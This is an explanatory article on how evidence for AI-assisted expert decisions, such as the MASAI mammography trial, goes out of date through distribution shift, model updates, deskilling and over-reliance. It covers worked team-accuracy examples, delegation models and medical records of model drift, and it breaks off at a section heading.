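# How the Evidence for AI-Assisted Expert Decisions Goes Out of Date: Data Shift, Model Updates and Deskilling

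## What a validation study shows and how its result can expire

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a human expert makes the final decision. Radiologists work this way when software marks suspicious areas on a scan, as do judges who see a computed risk score before setting bail. A validation study measures how well a model, or a team made up of an expert and a model, performs on a defined set of cases at a defined time. Organisations use such studies to decide whether to adopt a system.

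A validation study's result can go out of date if the cases change, the developer changes the model, or the experts change in how they use the advice or in what they can do without it. Most of the direct evidence for this comes from medicine, so conclusions about other professions rest largely on analogy.

### A hospital and its trial

Suppose a hospital brings AI into its breast screening programme in spring 2026 because of the results of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the trial's main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial team randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the software sorted the images for reading by one radiologist or two and helped the radiologists spot cancers. In the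 other group, two radiologists read the images without AI, as is standard. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

In spring 2029 the hospital's board asks whether the programme still performs as well as the trial suggested. The trial is evidence that, in southwest Sweden in 2021 and 2022, radiologists who worked with one version of one product found a larger share of cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. To apply this result in 2029, the board has to make four assumptions on which the trial has no data: that its patients and images resemble those in the trial, that the software behaves as it did then, that its radiologists are as skilled as the Swedish ones were, and that they treat the software's advice in the same way.

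The evidence is also older than its publication date suggests. The paper appeared in *The Lancet* more than three years after the last enrolment, and by 2029 more than six years will have passed since that enrolment. Some of the delay before publication was unavoidable, because the trial counted cancers that appeared in the two years after a screen.

### Three claims that a validation study can support

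People who cite a validation study often fail to distinguish three claims that each need their own evidence: that the model is accurate, that an expert using it outperforms an unaided expert, and that patients or clients do better.

Developers usually establish accuracy by running the model on stored cases with known answers. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that such a test measures only the model's performance, not what happens once a person receives its output. Even this evidence is often missing. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites an analysis of 100 commercial AI products for radiology in which 64% had no peer-reviewed evidence and only a small fraction had shown a clinical effect beyond diagnostic accuracy.

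An accurate model does not guarantee a good team. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis in which combinations of people and AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI alone outperformed the people. It also describes a radiology experiment in which AI predictions brought no improvement on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and combined them badly with their own information. How well a team appears to do also depends on what it is compared with. MASAI compared its AI-supported workflow with two radiologists, which is a harder test than a comparison with one. Many researchers also compare the team with the AI alone. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "complementarity" for cases where human involvement makes the final decisions better than the AI's own.

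MASAI's main measure of patient outcomes was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the result meets the trial's non-inferiority test, which allowed the AI group to be at most 20% worse, but does not establish an improvement. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presented the 12% difference as an effect of the AI, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced fewer cancers between screening rounds. The university also reported 44% less reading work, which is an advantage for a hospital short of radiologists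 but is not evidence for these claims.

The claims can also expire separately. A change in the cases or the software can invalidate the accuracy claim. The claim about the team also depends on the radiologists, and the claim about patients depends on what happens after the diagnosis. If treatment of late cancers improves, finding cancers early helps patients less, even if the team reads as well as before.

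### Change in the cases

Let *x* be the model's input for a case, such as the pixels of a mammogram, and *y* the correct answer, such as cancer or no cancer. P(*x*, *y*) describes how often each combination occurs. A distribution shift is a change in P(*x*, *y*) from the data used to test the model. According to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), Moreno-Torres and colleagues listed the competing names for such changes in 2012. Usage still varies, but most authors distinguish three kinds of shift.

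**Covariate shift** occurs when P(*x*) changes but P(*y*|*x*) does not. The model meets a different mix of cases, but any given case still has the same chance of being a cancer. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients but used for younger ones. *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that performance can suffer under such a shift unless the model is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it makes the best possible prediction for every input. Real models are most reliable where they had many examples to learn from. Even a Bayes-optimal model will make more errors if the new cases are more ambiguous than the old.

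**Label shift** occurs when P(*y*) changes but P(*x*|*y*) does not. The disease becomes more or less common, but patients who have it look the same as before. Suppose a certain blood result is nine times as common in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as in patients without it. In a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a patient with this result has a 50% chance of having it. Where 20% have sepsis, the chance is 69%. A model from the first hospital will still give every such patient in the second a 50% risk, which is too low.

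**Concept drift** is a change in P(*y*|*x*), meaning that the same input now calls for a different answer. This happens, for instance, when a new guideline moves the blood-sugar threshold at which doctors diagnose diabetes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) treats this as the hardest kind of shift, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers.

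The boundary between label shift and concept drift is not clear-cut, because label shift can also change P(*y*|*x*), as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* sets out. In the sepsis example, the chance of disease given the blood result rose from 50% to 69%. Under label shift, the new prevalence fully determines this change, so a developer who knows it can correct the model's outputs without retraining, but concept drift can't be corrected this way.

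A single event can fit more than one kind of drift. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, a review by an expert group at the UK's medicines regulator, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) describe a software update to mammography equipment that tripled the rate at which an unchanged AI system recalled women for further tests. They class this as covariate drift because the pixel values had changed, although one could equally argue that it was concept drift because the same pixel values now meant something different. They also warn that a fall in performance does not by itself identify its cause.

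A hospital may not notice the fall in accuracy, because measuring it requires the correct answers, which arrive late or never. For example, a radiologist learns about a missed cancer when the patient returns with a lump. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment.

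### Change in the model and in the experts

A model update is any change to the deployed system, such as retraining, recalibration, a new version or a different alarm threshold. Updating is the natural remedy for distribution shift, but the trial tested the old version. Guan and colleagues describe how a model that learns from new data can perform worse on rare conditions or patient groups that it used to handle well. The trial's results can therefore stop applying either because the hospital keeps the same software while its patients change or because it updates the software.

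The experts change as well. Deskilling occurs when using AI reduces a skilled expert's unaided performance, meaning how well they decide without the AI's advice. *AI as Teammate* (2026) attributes it to disuse, which can build up even when each act of delegation is reasonable. The best-known sign of it, reviewed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), is a contested observational finding that endoscopists' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work during training. It is harder to notice because trainees have no earlier performance to compare against.

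Over-reliance concerns decisions that the expert makes while using the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it as accepting incorrect AI advice. A stricter definition counts only cases where the expert could have known better, which excludes errors that would fool any radiologist, whatever their habits. Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, is one source of over-reliance. Deskilling is plausibly another, because a radiologist who can no longer recognise a subtle tumour unaided is less able to object when the software misses it.

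### What the changes do to the team's accuracy

Schoeffer and colleagues divide decisions with two options into four outcomes. The expert accepts right advice, accepts wrong advice, overrides right advice or overrides wrong advice. The final decision is correct when the expert accepts right advice or overrides wrong advice, and this gives a simple formula:

team accuracy = *a*·*s* + (1 − *a*)·*c*

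Here *a* is the AI's accuracy, *s* is the share of right advice that the expert accepts, and *c* is the share of wrong advice that the expert overrides. The formula applies only when the expert chooses between exactly two options, because with three or more, an expert could reject one wrong answer and pick another.

In an invented example, the unaided expert is right in 85% of cases. At validation, the AI is right in 90%, and the expert accepts 95% of its right advice and overrides 60% of its wrong advice. The team is then right in 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 91.5% of cases, better than either alone. The table adds a distribution shift that lowers the AI's accuracy to 80%, and a change of habit that leads the expert to accept nearly all of the AI's advice.

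| Situation | *a* | *s* | *c* | Team accuracy | Share of all advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At validation | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.915 | 0.895 |
| Shift alone | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.880 | 0.840 |
| Greater reliance alone | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.912 | 0.952 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.844 | 0.924 |

The shift alone lowers the team's performance by 3.5 percentage points, and greater reliance alone lowers it by 0.3. Together they lower it by 7.1 points, more than the 3.8 points their separate effects add up to. This takes the team below the 0.85 that the expert used to reach without help.

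The formula can also be written as *c* + *a*·(*s* − *c*), so each point of accuracy that the AI loses lowers the team's accuracy by *s* − *c* points. This difference is 0.35 at validation and 0.68 after the change of habit, because an expert who rarely overrides the AI passes on most of its errors. The same shift therefore lowers the team's accuracy almost twice as much after the change.

Over-reliance stays hidden as long as the AI performs well. In the example, the expert has lost half of their ability to catch the AI's errors, but the AI is wrong in only a tenth of cases, and the expert accepts correct advice slightly more often in the rest, which almost offsets the loss. If the AI were right more than about 91% of the time, the expert's greater reliance on it would even raise the team's accuracy, and a hospital that tracked only that accuracy would mistake the change for progress. Schoeffer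 makes the general point in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that blindly accepting more advice increases expected accuracy without improving the ability to tell right advice from wrong.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends reporting *s* and *c* separately. This matters because, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) explains, the same gain in team accuracy can come from accepting more correct advice or from discriminating better between correct and incorrect advice. Separate reporting also makes the change much easier to detect. By a standard sample-size calculation (80% power, 5% significance), a hospital would need about 140,000 decisions in each period, before and after the change, to detect the drop in team accuracy from 0.915 to 0.912. To detect the fall in *c* from 0.60 to 0.30, it would need only about 400 decisions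 in each period, including about 40 with wrong advice, provided it knows the correct answers.

Counting how often experts accept the advice is easier, since it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it is a poor substitute. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right in 66.7% of cases and people who follow it in 66.7% of cases. Their joint accuracy could lie anywhere between 33.3% and 100%, depending on which advice they follow. The acceptance rates in the last column of the table have the same weakness. When both changes occur, acceptance rises by only three points, from 89.5% to 92.4%. That rise would hardly alarm anyone, but an expert who had stayed as vigilant as before would have accepted 84%.

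The example makes two simplifications that matter for the hospital. It assumes the expert's behaviour stays the same as the AI gets worse, but a radiologist who notices a run of errors may become more careful. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people over-rely on automation that performs well and under-rely on it when its reliability is low. The formula also counts all errors equally. At MASAI's rates, about eight women in 1,000 had cancer, so a radiologist who cleared everybody would be right more than 99% of the time while missing every cancer. In screening, the formula has to be applied separately to women with and without cancer.

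### When the comparison itself moves

"The team beats the unaided expert" compares two levels of performance, and both can change. Suppose that in the last row of the table the expert's unaided performance has also fallen, from 0.85 to 0.76. The team is now right in 84.4% of cases and beats the unaided expert by 8.4 points, up from 6.5 at validation. The AI looks more valuable than it did at validation, although about one more patient in every fourteen receives a wrong decision. Comparing the team with the AI alone is misleading in the same direction. The team's lead over the AI has grown from 1.5 points to 4.4 because the AI has deteriorated faster than the team.

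The right comparison depends on the question. If the board wants to know whether to switch the software off tomorrow, it should compare the team with its radiologists as they are today, and in the example it should leave the software on. If it wants to know whether adoption was a good idea, it should compare the team with radiologists who never had the software. For patients, what matters is the team's absolute performance. If the board judges adoption using the first comparison, it will credit the AI with making up for a loss of skill that the AI may have caused.

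Wang and Baiocchi build this distinction into trial design. They separate the skilling effect (the difference in unaided performance between people who have been using the AI and people who never have) from the habituation effect (the difference in assisted performance between long-standing and first-time users). Few trials can distinguish the two effects. In their review of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them medical, only 51 accounted at all for behaviour that changes with repeated use. Trials that switch the advice on and off from one case to the next have a particular problem, because the "unaided" decisions come from people who saw the AI's advice a few cases earlier.

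The hospital in 2029 is in a weaker position than any of these trials. If its radiologists no longer read without the software, it cannot observe their unaided performance in routine work. Nor can it use the 73.8% sensitivity of MASAI's control group as an estimate, because that was measured in pairs of Swedish radiologists in 2021 and 2022. The hospital could still measure current unaided performance by asking some of its radiologists to read a set of old images with the software off. But it can only tell whether they have got worse since 2026 if it ran the same test before the software arrived.

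## Theories of how reliance and skill change with use

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) developed the usual explanation of why experts might lose skill while working with a reliable machine. It dealt with industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over routine control. Two mathematical models from 2026 apply similar reasoning to people who choose how much work to hand to an AI system.

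### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, began with designers who consider human operators unreliable. These designers automate as much as possible and leave operators the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. The operators end up watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from an automatic system is harder than the work the system replaced. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. This skill fades without use, so someone who has watched an automatic system for years may control the plant like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing, which manual operators used to acquire by arriving 15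 to 30 minutes before a shift. Operators take over only when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but lack of practice has left them with less.

Having operators monitor the computer doesn't work well either. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even motivated people could not keep their attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge also argued that operators have "an impossible task" if engineers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than they do, since even an attentive operator cannot then use their own judgement to check those decisions.

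She expected the problem to grow over time. The first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand and could draw on that experience, but their successors would never have done so. The first group risks losing its skills (deskilling), while the second risks never acquiring them (never-skilling). She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice.

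Bainbridge's argument does not transfer directly to AI advice, because her operator watches a machine that acts by itself, whereas a radiologist working with AI still decides every case. A radiologist who examines each image before looking at the software's marks gets as much practice as they would without the software. The argument applies to the extent that the radiologist relies on the software to search the image. Bainbridge briefly considered computers that advise, and warned that an operator who follows advice "is getting no practice in being 'intelligent'".

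She supported these claims with psychological experiments and examples from plants, not with measurements of how much skill operators lose or how soon. Later work supports parts of her account. Strauch's 2017 retrospective, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people noticed a system's failures better when they controlled it by hand than when they monitored its automatic control. This matters for AI advice because it suggests that doing a task helps people spot errors in it. Another review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable without removing the problems she described.

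### A model of adaptive delegation

In Bainbridge's plants, the designer decides what the machine does. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who makes that choice repeatedly and learns from the results. The person's skill *θ* runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work. Their reliance *p* is the share of tasks they hand to the AI. The AI's own skill *θ*ₐ stays constant. The expected loss on a task, a measure of how bad the work is, equals (1 − skill)² for whoever does it. Two equations describe how skill and reliance change:

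d*θ*/d*t* = *θ*(1 − *θ*) · [(1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) − Δ*pθ*]

d*p*/d*t* = *κp*(1 − *p*) · [(1 − *θ*)² − (1 − *θ*ₐ)²]

In the first equation, the tasks that people do themselves raise their skill, and the tasks they hand over let it decay at a rate set by Δ. In the second, reliance grows when the AI's expected loss is lower than the person's and shrinks when it is higher. The constant *κ* sets how fast people adjust. The factors in front of the brackets keep skill and reliance between 0 and 1.

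If reliance never changed, a person's final skill wouldn't depend on their starting skill. With Δ = 2, for example, a person who always hands over 30% of tasks settles at a skill of 0.54. When reliance responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes. Either the person is fully skilled and doesn't use the AI, or they hand over everything and their skill falls to 0, which represents the level to which an unused skill decays.

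The three people in the table all start with a skill of 0.40. The AI's skill is 0.50, *κ* is 3 and Δ is 2, as in Huang and Vishnoi's figures. The values are numerical solutions of the equations, and the unit of time is arbitrary.

| Time | Never uses AI: skill | Starts at 20% reliance: skill | Reliance | Starts at 30% reliance: skill | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
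| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.90 |

The person who starts at 30% improves at first, because they still do most of the work. But the AI remains better than they are, so they hand over more, and by time 2 their remaining practice no longer makes up for the decay. From then on, each loss of skill makes the AI look better by comparison, so they delegate more and lose more skill. The person who starts at 20% gets just enough practice to catch up with the AI at time 2. After that their own work is better, so they rely on the AI less and less.

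Huang and Vishnoi prove that a single boundary separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. The lower a person's skill, the less reliance it takes to cross the boundary. At a skill of 0.40, the boundary lies between 20% and 30% reliance.

Both people who delegate to the AI do better work at the start than the person without it, but in this example the advantage lasts only about a quarter of a time unit. Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI reaches a point after which they do worse than if they had never used it. This includes people who eventually become fully skilled, because they get there more slowly than they would have without AI.

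A better AI makes the loss of skill more likely, because it moves the boundary so that more starting points lead to low skill. It can also make the loss harder to notice by delaying the crossing, when a person working without AI begins to outperform one working with it. The crossing comes no later than when the person without AI reaches the AI's level. Starting from a skill of 0.40, that person takes 0.7 time units to reach an AI with a skill of 0.50, 5.1 for 0.80 and 10.9 for 0.90. A validation study that ended before the crossing would correctly report a benefit, even for people on their way to losing the skill.

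The crossing depends on the questionable assumption that practice without AI eventually makes everyone perfect. If it does, people who keep practising will eventually overtake an imperfect AI. But if radiologists level off below the AI's skill however much they practise, a radiologist who hands over every decision to the AI can keep outperforming those who work without it, for as long as the AI works as well as before. The lost skill would then matter only when the AI was unavailable or had become worse, for example because of a distribution shift.

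The model also leaves out much of what a team does. In it, nobody checks the tasks that go to the AI, so it can't represent over-reliance as a failure to catch errors. It assumes that people learn how well they and the AI are doing, although a radiologist may wait years to hear about a missed cancer. Huang and Vishnoi examine a variant in which people misjudge the AI, and find that more of them end up with low skill when they overestimate it. In another variant, people learn from the AI's output, which keeps their skill from falling to zero, but they can still end up with low skill. Huang and Vishnoi present the model as a description of possible patterns and do not calibrate it to human behaviour.

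### The "enrichment paradox" and its fit to data

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, go further and estimate how capable an AI has to be before human skill collapses. They write *H* for human capability, *D* for the share of tasks that people delegate and *K* for the AI's capability:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*²(1 − *D*)

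People learn at rate *α* from the tasks they do and forget at rate *β* on those they delegate. The small number *ε* lets someone who has lost the skill relearn it very slowly. People delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are, at a speed set by *γ*. They also delegate more when their colleagues do, and *δ* sets the strength of this effect.

The "paradox" is that a better AI can leave people less capable. In a simulation of 100 people, average capability stayed above 0.80 while *K* was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at *K* = 0.85 and 0.16 at *K* = 0.90. Park and colleagues therefore put the critical threshold at about 0.85. They estimate that GPT-4 had a *K* of 0.86 in March 2023, just above the threshold, by averaging its benchmark scores relative to human experts. Using a lower published estimate of its bar exam result gives 0.83, just below the threshold.

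Their evidence from individual fields is much weaker than the precision of these numbers suggests. For each field they took one figure for the decline in skill and one for the length of exposure, *t*, and calculated the forgetting rate as

*β* = −ln(1 − decline) / *t*

Park and colleagues calculated a rate of decline of 0.02 per week from the Polish colonoscopy study, which reported a relative fall of 21% in detection after 12 weeks. They calculated rates in the same way for students who had used GPT-4, people who navigate by GPS and airline pilots. Each fit uses one observation to estimate one unknown, so the formula reproduces any decline exactly and the match is no evidence for the model. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these fits have zero degrees of freedom.

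Some of the inputs don't measure a loss of skill. The students scored 17% below classmates who had learned without AI, which is closer to failing to learn a skill ("never-skilling") than to losing one. The pilot figure is a 38% failure rate on a test, counted as a 38% loss of capability. Specialists also disagree about deskilling in colonoscopy. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results of a different study "a reassuring signal".

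The main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. The average for OECD countries fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022, and Park and colleagues fitted the first equation to the seven averages from this period. They compared it with three simpler curves using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure that balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters. The model scored 4.4 points better than a straight line, but only 1.7 points better than logistic decay, a smooth S-shaped decline. By a common rule of thumb, a difference below 2 gives little reason to prefer one model over another. The averages are also a poor guide to the effects of technology, because 17 points of the 28-point fall came between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes the COVID-19 pandemic.

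A second fit covers 15 countries and 102 scores. Park and colleagues' model explains 94.6% of the variation with three parameters. The rival models fit slightly better but use 16 and 30 parameters, so Park and colleagues prefer their own for its simplicity. The comparison may make their model look simpler than it is, because its equation also needs a starting level for each country. If these levels came from the countries' first scores, they amount to 15 more parameters that are not counted.

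Neither kind of fit tests the feedback that is supposed to cause the collapse, because neither uses the second equation, which contains *K* and makes delegation respond to skill. Park and colleagues held delegation constant for individual fields, and for PISA they replaced it with the spread of the internet and smartphones. The fits are therefore compatible with the ordinary idea that unused skills fade, but they provide no evidence of a threshold.

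The threshold comes from the simulation, whose parameter values Park and colleagues chose. It is the point where the simulated curve falls most steeply, and a smooth decline can also have such a point. In the equations, full skill without delegation remains stable for every *K* below 1, and the earlier collapse appears only when random variation pushes simulated people across the boundary. The estimate that doing 20% of tasks without AI would preserve 92% more capability also comes from the simulation, as the difference between two simulated averages, 0.159 and 0.305. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis that long-term studies have yet to test.

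### What the models can contribute

In the models, a person can lose a skill without being lazy or using bad judgement, just by always giving the work to whichever of themselves or the AI currently does it better. The same behaviour can also bring a temporary benefit and a lasting loss in these models, so a short trial with good results doesn't rule out later harm.

These models also help researchers decide what to measure. Researchers need to track reliance and unaided performance separately, starting when people first get the AI. Huang and Vishnoi point out that the cases people choose to do alone may be unrepresentative, so unaided performance has to be measured on randomly selected cases. Finding that early reliance had no effect on later skill among people who started equally skilled would count against their model. Researchers could test the enrichment model by taking the AI away. It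 predicts that people who have lost most of their skill will barely recover, whereas Park and colleagues expect skill to return towards its old level under the simpler models.

Theory cannot show how large the loss is or how often it happens. The equations don't specify whether a time unit is a week or a decade, or how many radiologists start on the wrong side of the boundary. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate these quantities, but they illustrate the method with invented data. Their method also treats each observation period as one time unit, which fixes the speed of learning in advance. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) reports little empirical evidence so far that AI will cause widespread deskilling among professionals.

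### Whether the lost skills matter

Even if deskilling is common, it may be harmless. Teddy Rosenbluth's New York Times article *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* reports that doctors disagree. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told Rosenbluth that the big question about deskilling would be "So what?" Nobody minds that many doctors today would struggle to examine a heart or lungs without a stethoscope, which doctors commonly did in the 1700s.

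Wachter's stethoscope example concerns the skill of doing a task in an older way. It is a weak guide to other skills a team may need, such as checking a machine's judgement, because a stethoscope only carries sound, which the doctor still has to interpret.

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, makes a similar argument that also covers taking over when something goes wrong. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, he recalls worrying about how young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would deal with complications, because they did not know how to open the abdomen. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to open it, because the technology can handle many of those complications. This is one surgeon's recollection and not a study of outcomes, but it shows how a backup skill can become unnecessary.

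Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist at University College Hospital in London, told Rosenbluth that AI differs from earlier tools because developers train it for a particular moment, and its performance can change as conditions do. Even new ceiling lights can make its results less accurate. Doctors are supposed to protect patients from such errors, and Ahmad asks how he could spot them if he had lost his skills.

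His argument depends on whether people need to be able to do a task to notice mistakes in it. Wickens and Kessel's experiment suggests that doing the task helps people notice them, but some failures are visible without any clinical skill. When the mammography update described earlier tripled the recall rate, anyone counting recalls could have seen the change. Counting doesn't help a patient whose growth the AI has missed, because only a doctor who recognises the growth can correct the mistake. Hospitals may also need skilled readers to establish the correct answers they check the AI against.

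Wachter and Ahmad disagree less than the "So what?" suggests. Wachter also told Rosenbluth that deskilling could endanger patients while only some hospitals have AI, because a doctor who is used to AI may move to a hospital without it. He doubted that individual doctors would notice their own decline. A doctor who makes that move has to take over the whole task, so the skill becomes dispensable only when nobody needs it as a backup or to check the AI. In Chehade's account, surgery took 15 to 20 years to get close to that point, and in the meantime patients with complications still needed someone who could operate the old way.

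## Records of deployed models as patients and practice change

The equations in the previous section hold the AI's skill constant while the person's skill changes. To find out whether a real model stays accurate, researchers test it, unchanged, on later cases. Most use stored records, training a model on patients from earlier years and running it on patients from later years as if a hospital had been using it all along. Studies of models in actual use are scarcer. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of a shared monitoring service, mentions only a few recent reports of monitoring in routine operation.

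All the records discussed here come from medicine. A model for bank loans or bail decisions may go out of date faster or more slowly, depending on how quickly its cases change.

### How quickly fixed models decline

Some of the most detailed measurements come from heart surgery. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* (Dong, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 227,087 adults who had heart surgery in the UK between January 2012 and March 2019, 2.76% of whom died in hospital. The researchers trained five models on operations from 2012 to 2016 and tested them month by month on operations from 2017 onwards.

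One of their measures was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

AUC fell for all the models during the 27 months of testing, but at different rates. The trend for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, fell from 0.839 to 0.829. The trend for XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, fell from 0.843 to 0.825, and the trend for a neural network fell from 0.831 to about 0.79. XGBoost had the highest AUC at the start but finished behind the random forest, so a hospital that chose the best model in 2017 would no longer have had the best one two years later.

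These declines are small and less certain than the paper's P values suggest. At the overall death rate, an average month of the test period contains only about 70 deaths, so the monthly AUC varies a good deal by chance. To compare early 2017 with early 2019, Dong and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of the data and ran significance tests that treated each resample as a separate observation. Researchers choose the number of resamples, and with enough of them almost any difference becomes significant. Dong and colleagues also extended the trends to January 2030, almost 11 years beyond their data.

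Guan and colleagues describe a study that covers more patients, using 1.83 million Maryland discharge records from 2016 to 2018. It tested four models that predicted, at the time of an emergency admission, whether the patient would die in hospital. The models stayed useful for more than a year after training and then declined gradually. Ten-fold cross-validation, a standard test in which developers repeatedly hold back a tenth of the data, poorly predicted how long they would stay useful. This is unsurprising, because that tenth comes from the same period as the rest.

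Other models have kept their performance when deployed. Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, used 75,247 hospital stays to test a model that predicts death in hospital, both prospectively on new patients and on stored records from several sites. The AUC was between 0.84 and 0.89, with similar results in both kinds of test. The study shows that a model can rank new patients as well as those in stored records, but it did not follow the model for long, so it gives little evidence about how models age.

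All of these models worked on tables of patient data that are now at least six years old, so they are a poor guide to how fast the software a hospital buys in 2026 will age. They also give no reason to expect that a model will stay accurate for a fixed period. Rotalinti and colleagues note that gradual drift can take five to ten years, while abrupt drift can appear within days or weeks. The scanner update that tripled recall rates did more damage than two years of gradual change did to any heart surgery model. Change was uneven even in the heart surgery data, where the mix of urgent and planned operations shifted sharply in late 2017 and again in mid-2018. The models' combined performance score dropped at about the same times.

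### Ranking and calibration

A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong risks. Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. When a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them have the event. If a fault doubled every predicted risk, from 5% to 10% and from 20% to 40%, the order of the patients, and therefore the AUC, would stay the same. But a doctor who treats everyone above 20% would treat many people who don't need it.

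Long-term records suggest that calibration often worsens before ranking ability does. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, over nine years. The models' ranking ability remained stable while their calibration worsened, because both the frequency of the injury and its relation to the predictors had changed. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a Vanderbilt University thesis, found that models increasingly overestimated risk as the events they predicted became rarer. A hospital that monitored only the AUC, which measures ranking ability, would have missed the worsening calibration.

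It is less clear which kinds of model keep their calibration best. The thesis concludes that regression models, the older statistical type, need more frequent checks and updates than machine learning models. In the UK heart surgery data, however, logistic regression was the only model whose calibration showed no clear decline, although its AUC fell faster than the random forest's.

Prevalence alone can change what a prediction means. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so it flags nine in ten patients who have a disease and clears nine in ten who don't. The table shows its results in two groups of 1,000 patients.

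| Prevalence | Patients with the disease | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2% | 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The model gives the right answer for 90% of patients in both groups. But a doctor who learned to work with it at 10% prevalence is used to half of its alarms being false, and at 2% prevalence five out of six are. If neither the model nor the doctor's response to alarms changes, the number of unnecessary tests per case of disease found will rise from one to more than five.

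The correction for label shift mentioned in the first section works with odds, which are the risk divided by one minus the risk:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new prevalence / odds of disease at the old prevalence)

A patient with a predicted risk of 50% has odds of 1. A fall in prevalence from 10% to 2% multiplies the odds by (0.02/0.98) / (0.10/0.90), or 0.18, which gives a risk of about 16%, as in the table. The correction depends on sensitivity and specificity staying the same. They may change if, for example, the remaining cases are milder and harder to recognise.

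Rotalinti and colleagues point out that a hospital can run into difficulty even if the model's ranking and calibration do not worsen. If the hospital's patients become older and sicker, more of them will exceed the risk at which doctors start treatment. The model may be right about all of them, but the hospital still needs the staff and beds to treat them.

### Detecting a shift without outcomes

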